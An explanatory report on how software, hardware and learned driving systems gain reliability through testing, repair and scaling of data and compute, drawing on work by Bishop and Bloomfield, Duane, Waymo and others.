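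A wide bell curve is nearly flat around its peak, so it is close to an even spread there. The usual measure of its width is σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the failure rates, which ranges from 2.6 to 3.5 for seven versions of IBM and Stratus operating software. For σ = 3, if testing passes through the peak, four successive tenfold increases in exposure cut the failure rate by factors of about 5, 8, 13 and 21. Together they give almost exactly four nines for 10,000 times the exposure, as the k/t law would, but the early nines take more exposure than the law implies and the later ones take less.

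### The evidence from software

The classic measurements come from Adams, who reviewed the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems in a 1984 paper. Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, cite him as the first to measure that the chance of failure in a large system falls as k/t, where t is the time spent testing and k is a constant. The chance of failure from a single fault falls exponentially instead.

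Brady and colleagues find the even spread, a density proportional to 1/r, only among the rarer faults in Adams's tables. Among the frequent ones the density is closer to r^−1.5, so each tenfold step towards rarity has about three times as many faults as the last. If that pattern held throughout, the failure rate would fall only with the square root of exposure, and each nine would need 100 times the testing. Brady and colleagues also argue that Adams misdescribed his tables, so the match with the even spread depends on their correction. Bishop and Bloomfield report that Mullen later found a log-normal distribution fits the same IBM data better than Adams's power law. A log-normal is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and a wide one is hard to tell from an even spread over a few orders of magnitude, so the k/t law remains a reasonable approximation for this software under either fit.

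Brady and colleagues arrived at the law independently of Bishop and Bloomfield, using methods from thermodynamics, but part of their argument needs no physics. Suppose the chance of failure per test has only ever fallen, and is E after t tests. The tests must then have produced at least E × t failures on average. Each failure led to the removal of a fault, and the program started with N₀ faults, so there were at most N₀ failures and E cannot exceed N₀/t.

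Brady and colleagues go further and argue that large systems follow k/t over a wide range. They reason that E × t has a ceiling, and that any part of it that falls quickly represents few faults and soon stops mattering, which leaves a nearly constant k. This argument does not show that k is large enough to matter. For the 100 identical faults, E × t rises to a peak and then falls to almost nothing, which is consistent with everything they prove. To rule this out for large systems, they appeal to experience that such systems are notoriously hard to debug. Their case for the ceiling is therefore strong, but their claim that large programs stay close to k/t depends on the measurements.

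One consequence is that code that seldom runs contributes as much to the total failure rate as code that runs constantly. After t tests of the system, a component that runs once in every n tests has been tested only t/n times, so it is n times more likely to fail when it runs, but it runs n times less often. Engineers therefore cannot make a system reliable by perfecting only the parts that people use most. They can improve reliability by reusing components that have had far more testing elsewhere, but the newly written code will then cause most of the remaining failures.

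*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, gives a more direct check on whether each nine takes the same number of repairs. It uses an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who recorded the failure rates of six programs as they removed bugs one at a time. If faults are spread evenly over orders of magnitude of failure rate, every repair should cut a program's failure rate by about the same factor. A line with that property fitted all six programs, and its slope implies between 0.6 and 4.2 repairs per nine, depending on the program. But the fit is rough. In the program whose figures Butler and Finelli print, the later nines took more repairs than the first ones, as the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0026 over two repairs but only to 0.00077 over the next three.

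Bishop and Bloomfield tested their limit on the PODS experiment, in which researchers ran three versions of the same program on the same inputs and corrected a fault whenever the outputs disagreed. The versions had 31 distinct faults between them, so the limit implies a mean time between failures of at least 9 percent of the testing time so far. Most of the observed times were longer than that. One was much shorter because a repair had introduced a new fault, but this hardly affected the later growth in reliability. The test is easy to pass, since the limit is a worst case and any better result is consistent with it. Bishop and Bloomfield also knew the number of faults from the experiment itself, whereas in practice someone has to estimate it beforehand.

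Field data are messier. In one of two data sets collected by the software engineer Musa, the time between failures swung widely and sometimes fell below the limit, perhaps because usage kept changing. For the software of the Tropico-R telephone exchange, the time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the limit, and it dropped when customers installed new exchanges. Bishop and Bloomfield also tried a less pessimistic version of the formula that uses the failure rate at the start of service. It predicted the failure rate to within a factor of three as the rate fell from about one failure a day to about one a year, a span of 2.6 nines.

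### Duane's growth curves for hardware

Hardware engineers had found a similar pattern earlier. The US National Academies trace the modelling of reliability growth to a 1964 paper by Duane of General Electric. He plotted failures against test hours for several kinds of equipment, including hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine. The points lay roughly on a straight line on logarithmic scales, so the mean time between failures rises as a power of the test time, T^α.

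The exponent α, which engineers call the growth slope, depends on how quickly and how well a team repairs what fails. The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a British handbook on reliability and maintainability, says it is generally between 0.35 and 0.5. It associates 0.6 with a vigorous test programme and 0.1 with a project where reliability gets little attention during development. *Power law (Duane) model*, in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, gives 0.3 to 0.6 as typical for industry.

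If the time between failures grows as T^α, where T is the total test time, then raising it tenfold takes 10^(1/α) times the test time. Each additional nine therefore also multiplies the total number of failures by 10^((1−α)/α).

| Growth slope α | Test time needed for one more nine | Total failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,150 times as much | 215 times as many |
| 0.4 | 316 times as much | 32 times as many |
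| 0.5 | 100 times as much | 10 times as many |
| 0.6 | 46 times as much | 4.6 times as many |
| 1 (the k/t law) | 10 times as much | A constant number more |

On Duane's curves, hardware nines take much more testing than the k/t law implies, even in a well-run programme. The repair work can also grow with each nine. At a slope of 0.5, a team that wants one more nine will see nine times as many failures as it has seen in the whole programme so far. Karpathy's rule holds for repairs only when the slope is close to 1.

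In a worked example from NIST, a system failed ten times in 1,500 hours of testing, with a slope of 0.52 and a mean time between failures of 310 hours at the end. If it kept improving along the same line, it would need about 130,000 hours of testing, or 15 years of continuous running, to reach 3,100 hours between failures. Even the 310-hour figure is uncertain, because with only ten failures its 80 percent confidence interval runs from 158 to 549 hours.

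An example in the British manual appears to need far less testing for a tenfold gain because it compares two different measures. With a slope (α) of 0.4, 9,000 hours of testing raise the time between failures from 60 hours to 600. The 60 hours are an average over all the testing up to that point, including failures whose causes engineers had already removed, while the 600 hours describe the equipment at the end of testing. Measured the same way as the final figure, the starting value is 100 hours, so the gain is sixfold. A tenfold gain would take about 32,000 hours. The testing time is also sensitive to the slope, and the manual's 9,000 hours fall to 7,600 if α is 0.41.

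Slopes below 1 can have several causes. Teams take time to design repairs, and some repairs don't work. Some hardware fails by chance, in ways that no redesign removes. Rare faults may also outnumber frequent ones by more than they would if faults were evenly spread. The r^−1.5 density that Brady and colleagues saw among IBM's more frequent faults would by itself produce a slope of 0.5.

In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, doubts that hardware follows Duane's line for long. Jones examined 14 sets of failure times from military handbooks and one journal paper. Four showed no growth, and their final failure rates were two to five times the initial ones. Nine of the other ten fitted a simpler pattern, a short period of early failures followed by a constant rate. Across the ten sets with growth, the final rate averaged 17 percent of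 the initial rate, a gain of about three quarters of a nine. The best set gained 1.6 nines.

If Jones is right, much hardware testing adds less than one nine and then stops improving reliability. But his measure is fragile, because the initial rate in each set depends on when the first failure happened, and several sets have fewer than 20 failures. Some of the tests may also have measured a failure rate without anyone trying to lower it. His results are better evidence that reliability growth can stop than of where it usually stops.

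### Unnoticed failures, faulty repairs and new conditions

The k/t law assumes that somebody notices each failure and finds its cause. Bishop and Bloomfield considered a system in which engineers identify a fault only after it has caused d failures. The limit then rises from N/(e × t) to N × d/(e × t). With d = 4, the system fails up to four times as often after the same testing, and the engineers need four times the exposure to reach the same reliability. The next nine still takes ten times the exposure and the same number of repairs as the last one.

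The same arithmetic applies if nobody notices three failures out of four. A crash leaves a record, but a software agent that returns a plausible wrong answer may leave none. The undetected share of failures could also grow as the remaining ones become subtler. In that case d rises, and each nine takes more than ten times the exposure the last one did.

A faulty repair does less lasting harm than a change in conditions, because the new fault is subject to the same limit, k/t, with t counted from the date of the repair. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the failure rate to jump whenever people start using a system in a new way, and Brady and colleagues observe that a second tester often quickly finds important bugs in software that the first has finished testing. So t counts only exposure to the conditions the system will actually face.

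### Improving a system and proving its failure rate

Testing to improve a system uses failures to find faults, while testing to prove its reliability measures a version that nobody changes during the test. To be 95 percent sure that a system fails less than once per 10,000 hours, a tester needs about 30,000 hours without a failure, even if the system is perfect. The next nine takes 300,000 hours. Proving each additional nine therefore takes ten times as much testing, however the faults are distributed.

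Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test aircraft and other systems on which lives depend. These systems were commonly required to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, or about ten billion hours between failures. One copy of the system would have to run for 1.14 million years to produce one expected failure, and 10,000 copies would have to run for 114 years. Predicting the final failure rate from the trend as bugs are fixed does not shorten the testing enough. In one program for which they give data, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear even if the downward trend held perfectly. Testing could succeed only for a system that rarely receives an input and can process test inputs very fast. For example, a system that receives one input a day and handles it in a tenth of a second could be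 tested in 1.3 years.

With k = 5, a team needs 50,000 hours of testing and repair to reach 10,000 hours between failures, and then 30,000 failure-free hours to prove it. Any repair during the proof changes the system, so strictly the count has to start again. Bishop and Bloomfield's limit gives a guaranteed failure rate without this proof, from the number of faults alone, but if a program started with three or more faults, the guaranteed time between failures is shorter than the testing already done.

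### When every nine takes the same number of years

In the k/t law, t is hours of exposure, so calendar time matters only through how fast those hours accumulate. If a company tests with a fleet of constant size and reaches some failure rate after one year, it will reach a tenth of that rate after ten years and a hundredth after 100.

Suppose total exposure T grows exponentially at a rate g per year. The failure rate k/T then shrinks at the same rate, so each additional nine takes 2.3/g years, the time exposure takes to grow tenfold. The number of failures per year is the failure rate, k/T, times the exposure per year, g × T, which equals k × g. This number stays constant because the fleet grows as fast as each vehicle improves.

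If k = 5, the imagined car company whose fleet drives ten times as far every two years has about six faults to repair each year, a steady workload for a team of constant size.

If the fleet then stops growing, the next nine takes nearly eight years instead of two, and the one after that takes 78. Progress slows because the engineers have ever fewer failures to learn from and less to repair, though an outsider might blame a lack of effort.

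Waymo's driverless mileage grew tenfold every 20 months, so the k/t law would imply a new nine at the same pace, but its airbag crashes suggest one about every four years. Measured against miles, that slower pace is a growth slope of about 0.4, well within the usual range for Duane's hardware curves, though there are so few crashes that the slope could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. The comparison is also loose because software repairs cannot remove every crash that other drivers cause, and because the software is a learned system. It improves through training on more data as well as through repairs, and with training the error rate follows power laws with their own exponents.

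## Training on more data and compute: how a learned system's errors fall

When engineers train a learned system on more examples, usually with a larger model and more computation, its error E tends to fall as a power law, E ∝ C^(−a). Here C is the amount of data or computation, and a larger exponent a means the error falls faster.

### The price of a nine under a power law

Cutting the error tenfold takes 10^(1/a) times the resource, so the price of a nine depends heavily on a.

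| Exponent a | Resource needed for one more nine | Resource needed for two more | Error left after ten times the resource | Years per nine if the resource grows tenfold every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | 10% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times | 32% | 4 |
| 0.25 | 10,000 times | 100 million times | 56% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 10 billion times | 10²⁰ times | 79% | 20 |

The first row is the k/t law for finding and fixing faults. The last column assumes the same growth as the imagined car company's fleet. With an exponent of 0.25, doubling the resource removes only 16 percent of the errors.

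According to *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), Hestness and colleagues showed in 2017 that in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition, accuracy improves as a power of the amount of training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that a power law held for language models over seven orders of magnitude.

Kaplan's team measured loss, a penalty that grows as a model gives less probability to the actual next word. Loss is not a failure rate, so cutting it tenfold is not the same as adding a nine of reliability. The exponents relating loss to computation are also small in many language-model experiments, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, so large increases in computation can reduce loss only modestly.

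### Why errors fall as a power of the data

The leading explanation is that a learned system masters common situations before rare ones. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks, which it learns in order of how often they are needed to predict the data. If the frequencies of the chunks follow a power law, the loss also falls as a power law.

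Suppose a system meets many kinds of situation, and the kth most common kind occurs 1/k² as often as the most common, so the second occurs a quarter as often and the third a ninth as often. This is a form of Zipf's law, in which frequency falls as a power of rank. Suppose also that the system fails in every situation of a kind it has not yet learned, and in no others.

| Kinds of situation learned | The rarest of them occurs once in | Error rate |
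|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 situations | 39% |
| 10 | 160 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 16,000 | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 million | 0.061% |

Once a system has learned the first few kinds of situation, learning ten times as many cuts its error about tenfold. But the hundredth most common kind occurs only a hundredth as often as the tenth, so the system needs about 100 times the examples to come across it. The error therefore falls as the square root of the number of examples, an exponent of 0.5.

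More generally, if the kth kind of situation occurs in proportion to k^(−s), with s greater than 1, the exponent for data is 1 − 1/s. The more slowly the frequency declines, the more data each nine requires. With s = 4/3, the exponent is 0.25, and one more nine requires 1,000 times as many kinds and 10,000 times as many examples.

This is the same calculation that Bishop and Bloomfield made for faults, except that the system learns situations instead of engineers repairing faults. Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) analyses a simple model of this kind and shows that the exponent depends on how the data are distributed. Evenly spread faults need a constant number of repairs per nine, but under Zipf's law with s = 2 the system must learn ten times as many situations for each nine as for the last. Engineers don't have to work on each situation separately, though, because the system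 learns them all together in training. Karpathy's "constant amount of work" could therefore still hold for engineers' hours while the data and computation multiply.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Michaud and colleagues confirmed it on artificial datasets, where they knew the frequencies in advance. They then automatically sorted a language model's behaviour into skills and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly fit the model's scaling exponent. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that the frequencies of board positions also follow a power law when AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, plays Connect Four and Pentago. This establishes a long tail in the data, but not the order in which the program learns.

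Driving data are lopsided. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used an NVIDIA dataset of more than 8,000 hours and found that 91.8 percent of the selected data showed a car keeping its lane, 5.2 percent a turn and 3 percent a lane change. As the researchers added data, the model's error fell faster on lane keeping than on lane changes, as would be expected if it learned the most common maneuvers first. However, lane changes may simply be harder to predict.

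### Waymo's scaling study

Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo ran the largest test of power laws in driving. They used 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by the company's safety drivers to train 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model received five seconds of traffic history and predicted the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users. The input consisted of positions, speeds, traffic lights and the shape of the road, with no camera images.

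The team trained models at seven computing budgets, the largest a little over 100 times the smallest. At each budget, they looked for the best balance between model size and number of training examples. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of examples as C^0.44, where C is the amount of computation. One hundred times the computation therefore works best with about 18 times the parameters and eight times the examples. At the same budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model.

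The loss of the best models fell roughly as a power of computation, but the points curved, and a power law plus a constant fitted them much better. To test driving, the team adapted the models to steer one car through 30-second simulated scenarios, in which some of the surrounding traffic reacted to the car and some replayed recorded movements. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible paths, and the car began to follow the one that best combined agreement with the others and progress along the route. A scenario counted as a failure if the car collided with something or travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had.

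The number of failures fell as the pretraining computation grew, and the team fitted a power law plus a constant to it as well. This is the best evidence that training on more data and computation makes a driving system fail less often, and not only predict better. It doesn't show how much computation another nine would take. Cutting failures tenfold within a hundredfold range of computation would need an exponent of at least 0.5 and a constant close to zero. Beyond that range, a system can gain another nine only if the constant is below a tenth of its present failure count.

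Baniodeh and colleagues describe the failures as falling "as a power law", but say in their discussion that the range of computation is too short to establish one. For two measures of prediction error, a parabola fitted the data better than a power law, though they expect the parabola to be unreliable at larger scales.

The study also provides little evidence about the rare failures that matter most. At the rates in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 21 injury crashes in 5.6 million miles and about one with a serious injury. Professional safety drivers would probably have fewer, so the training data can contain hardly any. Testing has the same problem. At the data's average speed of 12.5 mph, a 30-second scenario covers about a tenth of a mile, and a random set would need about 14 million scenarios to contain one injury crash at Waymo's current driverless rate. The team chose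 interesting and diverse test scenarios, which makes trouble more common, but the failure count includes driving too boldly or too timidly as well as collisions, so it could fall entirely because the system imitates human pace more closely.

Waymo's public summary of the study, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), makes a stronger claim than the study does. It says developers can begin to know "with certainty" that better and larger datasets and models will improve performance. The company is more cautious in its engineering. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), its cars carry a separate system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and nothing can replace experience gained without a human in the car.

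Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial reason to say so, because a shortcut would help rivals with fewer driverless miles. Still, its use of an independent checker suggests it does not expect scaling alone to achieve the remaining nines of reliability.

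### Better predictions without better driving

Other teams have found that prediction keeps improving with more data even after driving stops improving. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained models on between 10,000 and 4 million recorded driving demonstrations, the largest set amounting to about 30,000 hours. The average distance between the path a model predicted and the path the human driver took fell as the amount of data to the power −0.188. Over the 400-fold range, this error fell to about a third. At that rate, a further tenfold cut would take about 200,000 times the data, or some 6 billion hours of driving.

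In simulations where the model controlled the car, Zheng and colleagues found no power law. Scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily. Safety and comfort scores rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. The team suspects that once predictions are fairly accurate, small remaining discrepancies rarely affect safety. The simulations covered only 100 scenarios, which the team had not matched to the 1,300 it used for the prediction test.

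Naumann and colleagues saw a sharper break. Their model's predictions kept improving as training data grew from 16 hours to 8,192, but when it drove in NVIDIA's simulator, the average distance before the car left the road stopped improving at 256 hours, at about one kilometre. A larger model did not help. The test was easy, with two highway scenarios and little traffic.

Imitation has a known weakness that could explain the plateau. The system learns what a good driver does from positions that a good driver reaches, so a small mistake puts it in a position it has rarely seen, where it is more likely to make another. *Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models* (2025) gives an example at intersections. The model always reached its goal when it only had to predict a path, but when it had to drive, replanning as it went, it covered 76 percent of the route going straight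 and 45 percent turning right.

Baniodeh and colleagues attribute the earlier mismatches to comparing models that differed in architecture and training method as well as size, whereas their own study changed only the scale. That doesn't explain the result of Naumann and colleagues, who also kept the design fixed and varied the data. A more likely reason is that the NVIDIA model worked from camera images, and simulated images differ from real ones. Waymo's models received positions and speeds, which a simulator can reproduce exactly. The Waymo team also enlarged models and data together.

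*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the training method matters too. It compares policies trained to imitate human drivers with policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which the system practises in simulation and receives rewards for good results. Both kinds learned from scenes without traffic lights in a public Waymo dataset, then drove in unseen ones. The table gives the share of vehicles that collided with another vehicle.

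| Training scenes | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.3% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 10.7% | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 7.3% | 2.3% |
| 20,000 | 6.0% | |
| 80,000 | 7.3% | |

Between 100 and 10,000 scenes, the collision rate fell with an exponent of about 0.2 for imitation and 0.3 for reinforcement learning. At those rates, adding a nine would take about 100,000 times as many scenes with imitation and about 2,000 times as many with reinforcement learning. Beyond 10,000 scenes, the imitation policy did not improve with eight times as much data. Jeon and colleagues conclude that scaling laws hold in both cases because the fits correlate highly with the data, but the lack of improvement over that eightfold increase makes the fits poor support for extrapolation. The reinforcement-learning exponent also partly reflects longer training, since the team gave the larger sets up to ten times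 as many training steps.

Internally, the policies became better at ignoring distant vehicles as the data grew, but in near-collisions they still registered the dangerous vehicle too late. Average scores can thus improve while performance in rare, critical cases lags behind.

Outside driving, a system can even perform better as its prediction error rises. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) describes an adjustment that improved planning but worsened predictions in experiments with world models, which predict how a simulated environment will respond to a robot's actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and vehicles, calls prediction loss on unseen data a weak guide to success when a system acts for itself.

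### Floors under the curve

A power law with a floor has the form E = E∞ + A × C^(−a), where C is the amount of data or compute and E∞ is the error that remains however much is added. On a logarithmic chart, the curve starts as a straight line and bends towards the horizontal. For reliability, the floor matters more than the exponent because it limits how many nines the system can reach.

Naumann and colleagues fitted such a curve to three measures of prediction error. The exponents were all about 0.4, but the floors ranged from 35 to 54 percent of the starting error. Even infinite data would therefore have improved this model by less than half a nine. They calculated that, starting from 8,192 hours of driving, cutting the error in the predicted endpoint by 1 percent would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 percent about 29,000, and 5 percent about 273,000, or 31 years of driving around the clock.

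The error floor was largely due to the model. When the team enlarged the model from 18.4 to 31.5 million parameters, it matched the smaller version's best result with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192. A small model cannot store everything in a large dataset, so more data mostly repeats what it has already learned or cannot learn. A fitted floor is therefore a limit of one design, and engineers can often lower it by changing the design.

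Some error floors exist because the world is unpredictable. For example, no model can always predict whether a pedestrian at a corner will turn left or right. This limits prediction more than safety, because a car can slow down enough to cope with either. Baniodeh and colleagues considered such unpredictability as a cause of the constant in their fits, but they mainly suspect the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and the sparse description of each scene.

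*RoboJEPA* (2026) studied robot world models with up to 8 billion parameters. It fitted several curves to the smaller models' results and kept the one that best predicted the two largest models, a curve whose exponent changes with computation. On each of two robot benchmarks, this curve and its closest competitor implied nearly the same error floor, and the models were already close to it with their current training and data.

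*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a formula from Khatri and colleagues in which a language model's success rate rises towards a plateau, A, as reinforcement learning uses more computation. Well past the midpoint of the rise, the remaining gap to A shrinks as a power of computation. If A is 100 percent, failures follow a power law and more computation keeps adding nines. If A is 95 percent, at least one attempt in 20 fails however long the training lasts.

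Few training runs get close enough to the plateau to measure it, so many researchers use a simpler formula in which each doubling of computation adds the same number of percentage points. That can't continue up to 100 percent, so the formula can't predict the later nines. In mathematics, forecasts from both formulas were reliable up to about twice the computation, but they varied more in coding and planning. Even if errors fell in inverse proportion to computation (an exponent of 1), another nine would take ten times the computation, which is beyond that range.

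Forecasts of driving error were also inaccurate. Naumann and colleagues fitted curves to runs with up to 2,048 hours of data to predict how much data the model would need to reach a given error. The model needed 4,096 hours to reach an error predicted to take 2,593, and 8,192 hours to reach one predicted to take 4,793. For turns, the forecast at 8,192 hours was too low by a factor of three.

Extrapolation is difficult partly because several formulas can fit the same points. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reports that exponents change with how a network learns and how researchers prepare the data, and that the power-law form may be an artefact of fitting too rigid a curve. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) also shows that if every run uses the same ratio of data to parameters, the effects of model size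 and data rise and fall together, and a fit can separate them only through the difference between their exponents. Waymo's team varied the ratio within each budget, which makes its estimates of the best balance between model size and data more trustworthy than its extrapolations.

### Choosing examples instead of adding them

The power laws above apply when a team adds more data of the same mixture, most of which repeats common situations. In the Zipf example, a system needs well over a million random examples to learn 1,000 kinds of situation. If it were given one example of each kind, it would need only 1,000. Its error would then fall in inverse proportion to the number of examples, raising the exponent from 0.5 to 1.

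In *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Sorscher and colleagues showed that error can in theory fall exponentially with the size of the remaining dataset, given a good enough way to rank examples and discard the least useful. In their image classification experiments, error did fall faster than a power law. The difficulty is that the ranking has to identify useful examples before anyone has trained on them.

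Zheng and colleagues picked two types of side-road scenario on which their driving model did badly, and raised the number of training examples of each while holding the total at 2 million. Doubling the examples cut the error in those scenarios by 9.7 to 16.9 percent, and quadrupling them cut it by 22.8 to 32.9 percent. By their power law, doubling the whole dataset would cut the average error by about 12 percent. Adding a few hundred or thousand chosen demonstrations therefore reduced the error in these scenarios about as much as adding 2 million unselected ones would reduce the average error.

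The gain applies only to the chosen scenarios, and adding more of the selected examples also brings diminishing returns. The figures imply an exponent of between 0.15 and 0.29 for the number of examples of the rare type, little better than the 0.188 for data in general. Selection takes little extra data here because the rare types start with so few examples. A team would have to repeat the selection for every kind of situation in the long tail, including those it has not yet noticed.

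Other ways of getting more out of the same data give only a one-time gain. Baniodeh and colleagues found that training on ten miles of other vehicles' observed driving helps a model as much as training on two or three miles of driving by Waymo's own drivers. If a technique makes a dataset worth ten times as much, an exponent of 0.188 turns that into about a fifth of a nine, and the next nine still requires multiplying the data by the same factor as before. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) claims that training small onboard models to copy much larger ones gives them "much better scaling laws". The benefit would last if the curve became steeper, because each later nine would then require a smaller multiple of data, whereas a lower curve with the same slope would be another one-time gain.

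### Image classification from 2010 to 2017

The annual ImageNet challenge provides a record of image classification errors over the years on a nearly fixed test. Programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the correct category was not among a program's five guesses.

| Year | Winner's top-5 error | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 0.5 |
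| 2011 | 25.8% | 0.6 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 0.8 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 0.9 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 1.2 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 1.4 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 1.5 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 1.6 |

The error fell by 1.1 nines in seven years, or one nine every six and a half years. Progress was fastest between 2011 and 2015, at one nine every five years, after teams adopted deep neural networks. In the last two years it slowed to one nine every ten years. The challenge's main training set stayed at about 1.2 million photographs throughout, so the improvement came from better designs, larger models and more computation. A scaling exponent for data would have predicted none of this improvement, which is a reason not to use a power law measured on one design to forecast progress across a whole field.

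Karpathy, then a doctoral student, labelled 1,500 of the test photographs to provide a human comparison and got 5.1 percent wrong by the same measure. The 2015 winning program did better, and the organisers ended the challenge after 2017.

By then, wrong answers in the test were starting to limit what it could measure. If 1 percent of the recorded answers are wrong, a program whose true error falls from 10 percent to 1 percent and then to 0.1 percent will show measured errors of about 11, 2 and 1.1 percent. The second tenfold improvement looks less than twofold. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 6 percent of the labels were wrong in ImageNet's validation set, the photographs that researchers commonly use to compare programs. Top-5 scoring hides many such mistakes, because the true and the recorded category can both be among the five guesses. When only one guess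 is allowed, a perfect classifier would appear to be wrong at least 6 percent of the time, so nobody could use those labels to tell whether a program had reached its second nine.

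## Finding rare failures faster than they occur in use

Repairs and training both need examples of failure, but a system fails less often as it improves, so developers try to find rare failures sooner than ordinary use would reveal them. As with training data, a method may only shift the curve once, or it may change the slope so that each further nine takes a smaller multiple of exposure.

### Why rarity slows learning as well as measurement

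To measure a failure rate to within 30 percent with 90 percent confidence, testers need to observe about 30 failures, however rare the failures are. At one failure per million miles, that takes about 30 million miles. With one more nine of reliability, it takes about 300 million.

Learning from rare events can be harder than counting them. Liu and Feng explain why for neural networks in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024). Training a network involves calculating how its parameters should change to reduce the error on each example, then averaging these corrections over a batch. If only dangerous moments carry information about safety, the corrections from ordinary driving cancel out on average but add noise to any one batch. Liu and Feng prove that if dangerous moments make up a share p of the data, the variance of the averaged correction is at least 1/p times what it would be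 with the ordinary corrections set to zero. They call this growth exponential because they measure rarity in powers of ten.

The useful part of the average also shrinks, in proportion to p, so the number of examples needed to distinguish it from the noise grows as 1/p² if the ordinary examples are kept and as 1/p if they are left out. The table assumes that every dangerous example pushes the network in the same direction, that every ordinary example pushes it equally hard in a random direction, and that the target is again 30 percent precision.

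| Share of dangerous examples | Examples needed, ordinary ones set to zero | Examples needed, ordinary ones included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 3 billion |
| 1 in a million | 30 million | 30 trillion |

In the last column, an event that is ten times rarer takes 100 times the data.

Real training is probably less wasteful than that. Liu and Feng say their assumption about noise fits best at the start, when the parameters are random, whereas a network that already handles ordinary driving should need only small corrections. The theorem also assumes that a system learns almost nothing about danger from ordinary driving. People typically learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training, and Liu and Feng suggest that systems that generalize better might also manage without huge numbers of rare examples.

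*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) describes a related problem for systems that learn from rewards. If an accident has probability p, the penalty for it must be far larger than 1/p, or it will hardly affect the average reward. The variance of the reward then grows as p times the square of the penalty, which is also far larger than 1/p. For a one-in-a-million accident, both the penalty and the variance exceed a million. The paper proposes imposing fixed safety constraints on the learned driver instead of relying on learning for this part of the task.

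### Mining a fleet for rare scenes

Companies with many cars on the road can search their recordings for the few moments worth learning from. Liu and Feng cite a 2021 Tesla patent application, under Karpathy's name, for "shadow mode" testing, which compares a human driver's actions with those the software would have taken and flags the differences. They note that the literature gives no details of how the method works.

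Waymo uses an automated critic, a set of models that review driving and flag poor behaviour. Waymo says it then generates better alternatives to the flagged behaviour, trains the driving software on them, tests the result in simulation and has the critic check the fix. The new version goes on the road only after a separate safety review. The critic reviews millions of road miles a week, leaving engineers free to study the hardest cases.

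Mining fleet data for near misses helps because they are much more common than crashes. Suppose a fleet has one crash per million miles and one near miss per 10,000. Including near misses gives it about 100 times as many events to learn from per mile, equivalent to two nines of extra exposure. If crashes and near misses then become rarer at the same rate, the ratio stays at 100. Mining therefore reduces the miles needed for each nine by the same factor, and each nine still takes ten times as many miles as the last.

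Picking rare scenes out of fleet recordings can change the slope when effort is measured in labelled examples or computation, because people and computers no longer have to process the ordinary miles. This is like the earlier Zipf example with one example of each kind of situation. The fleet still has to drive far enough to record the rare scenes.

In the 2022 preprint of their paper, Liu and Feng argue that training data must include near misses as well as crashes, because the system needs to learn from both successes and failures. They add that much of the recording before a crash may contain nothing dangerous, which makes it hard to define what a trigger should detect.

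A trigger also misses failures that its designers did not anticipate. A hard-braking trigger, for example, will not flag a car that narrowly misses, at full speed, a pedestrian it never detected. Waymo says that without a good critic its driving software risks "grading its own homework", but the company builds the driver, the simulator and the critic on the same underlying model. If that model misreads a scene, all three may misread it, and the fault could cause many failures before anyone notices.

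### Closed-loop simulation and generated worlds

Simulation can produce situations that no car in the fleet has met. In an open-loop simulation, the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements whatever the tested car does. A closed-loop simulation lets the traffic react to the car, so it can show what happens after the car swerves or brakes. It also allows reinforcement learning, with the critic scoring the driving.

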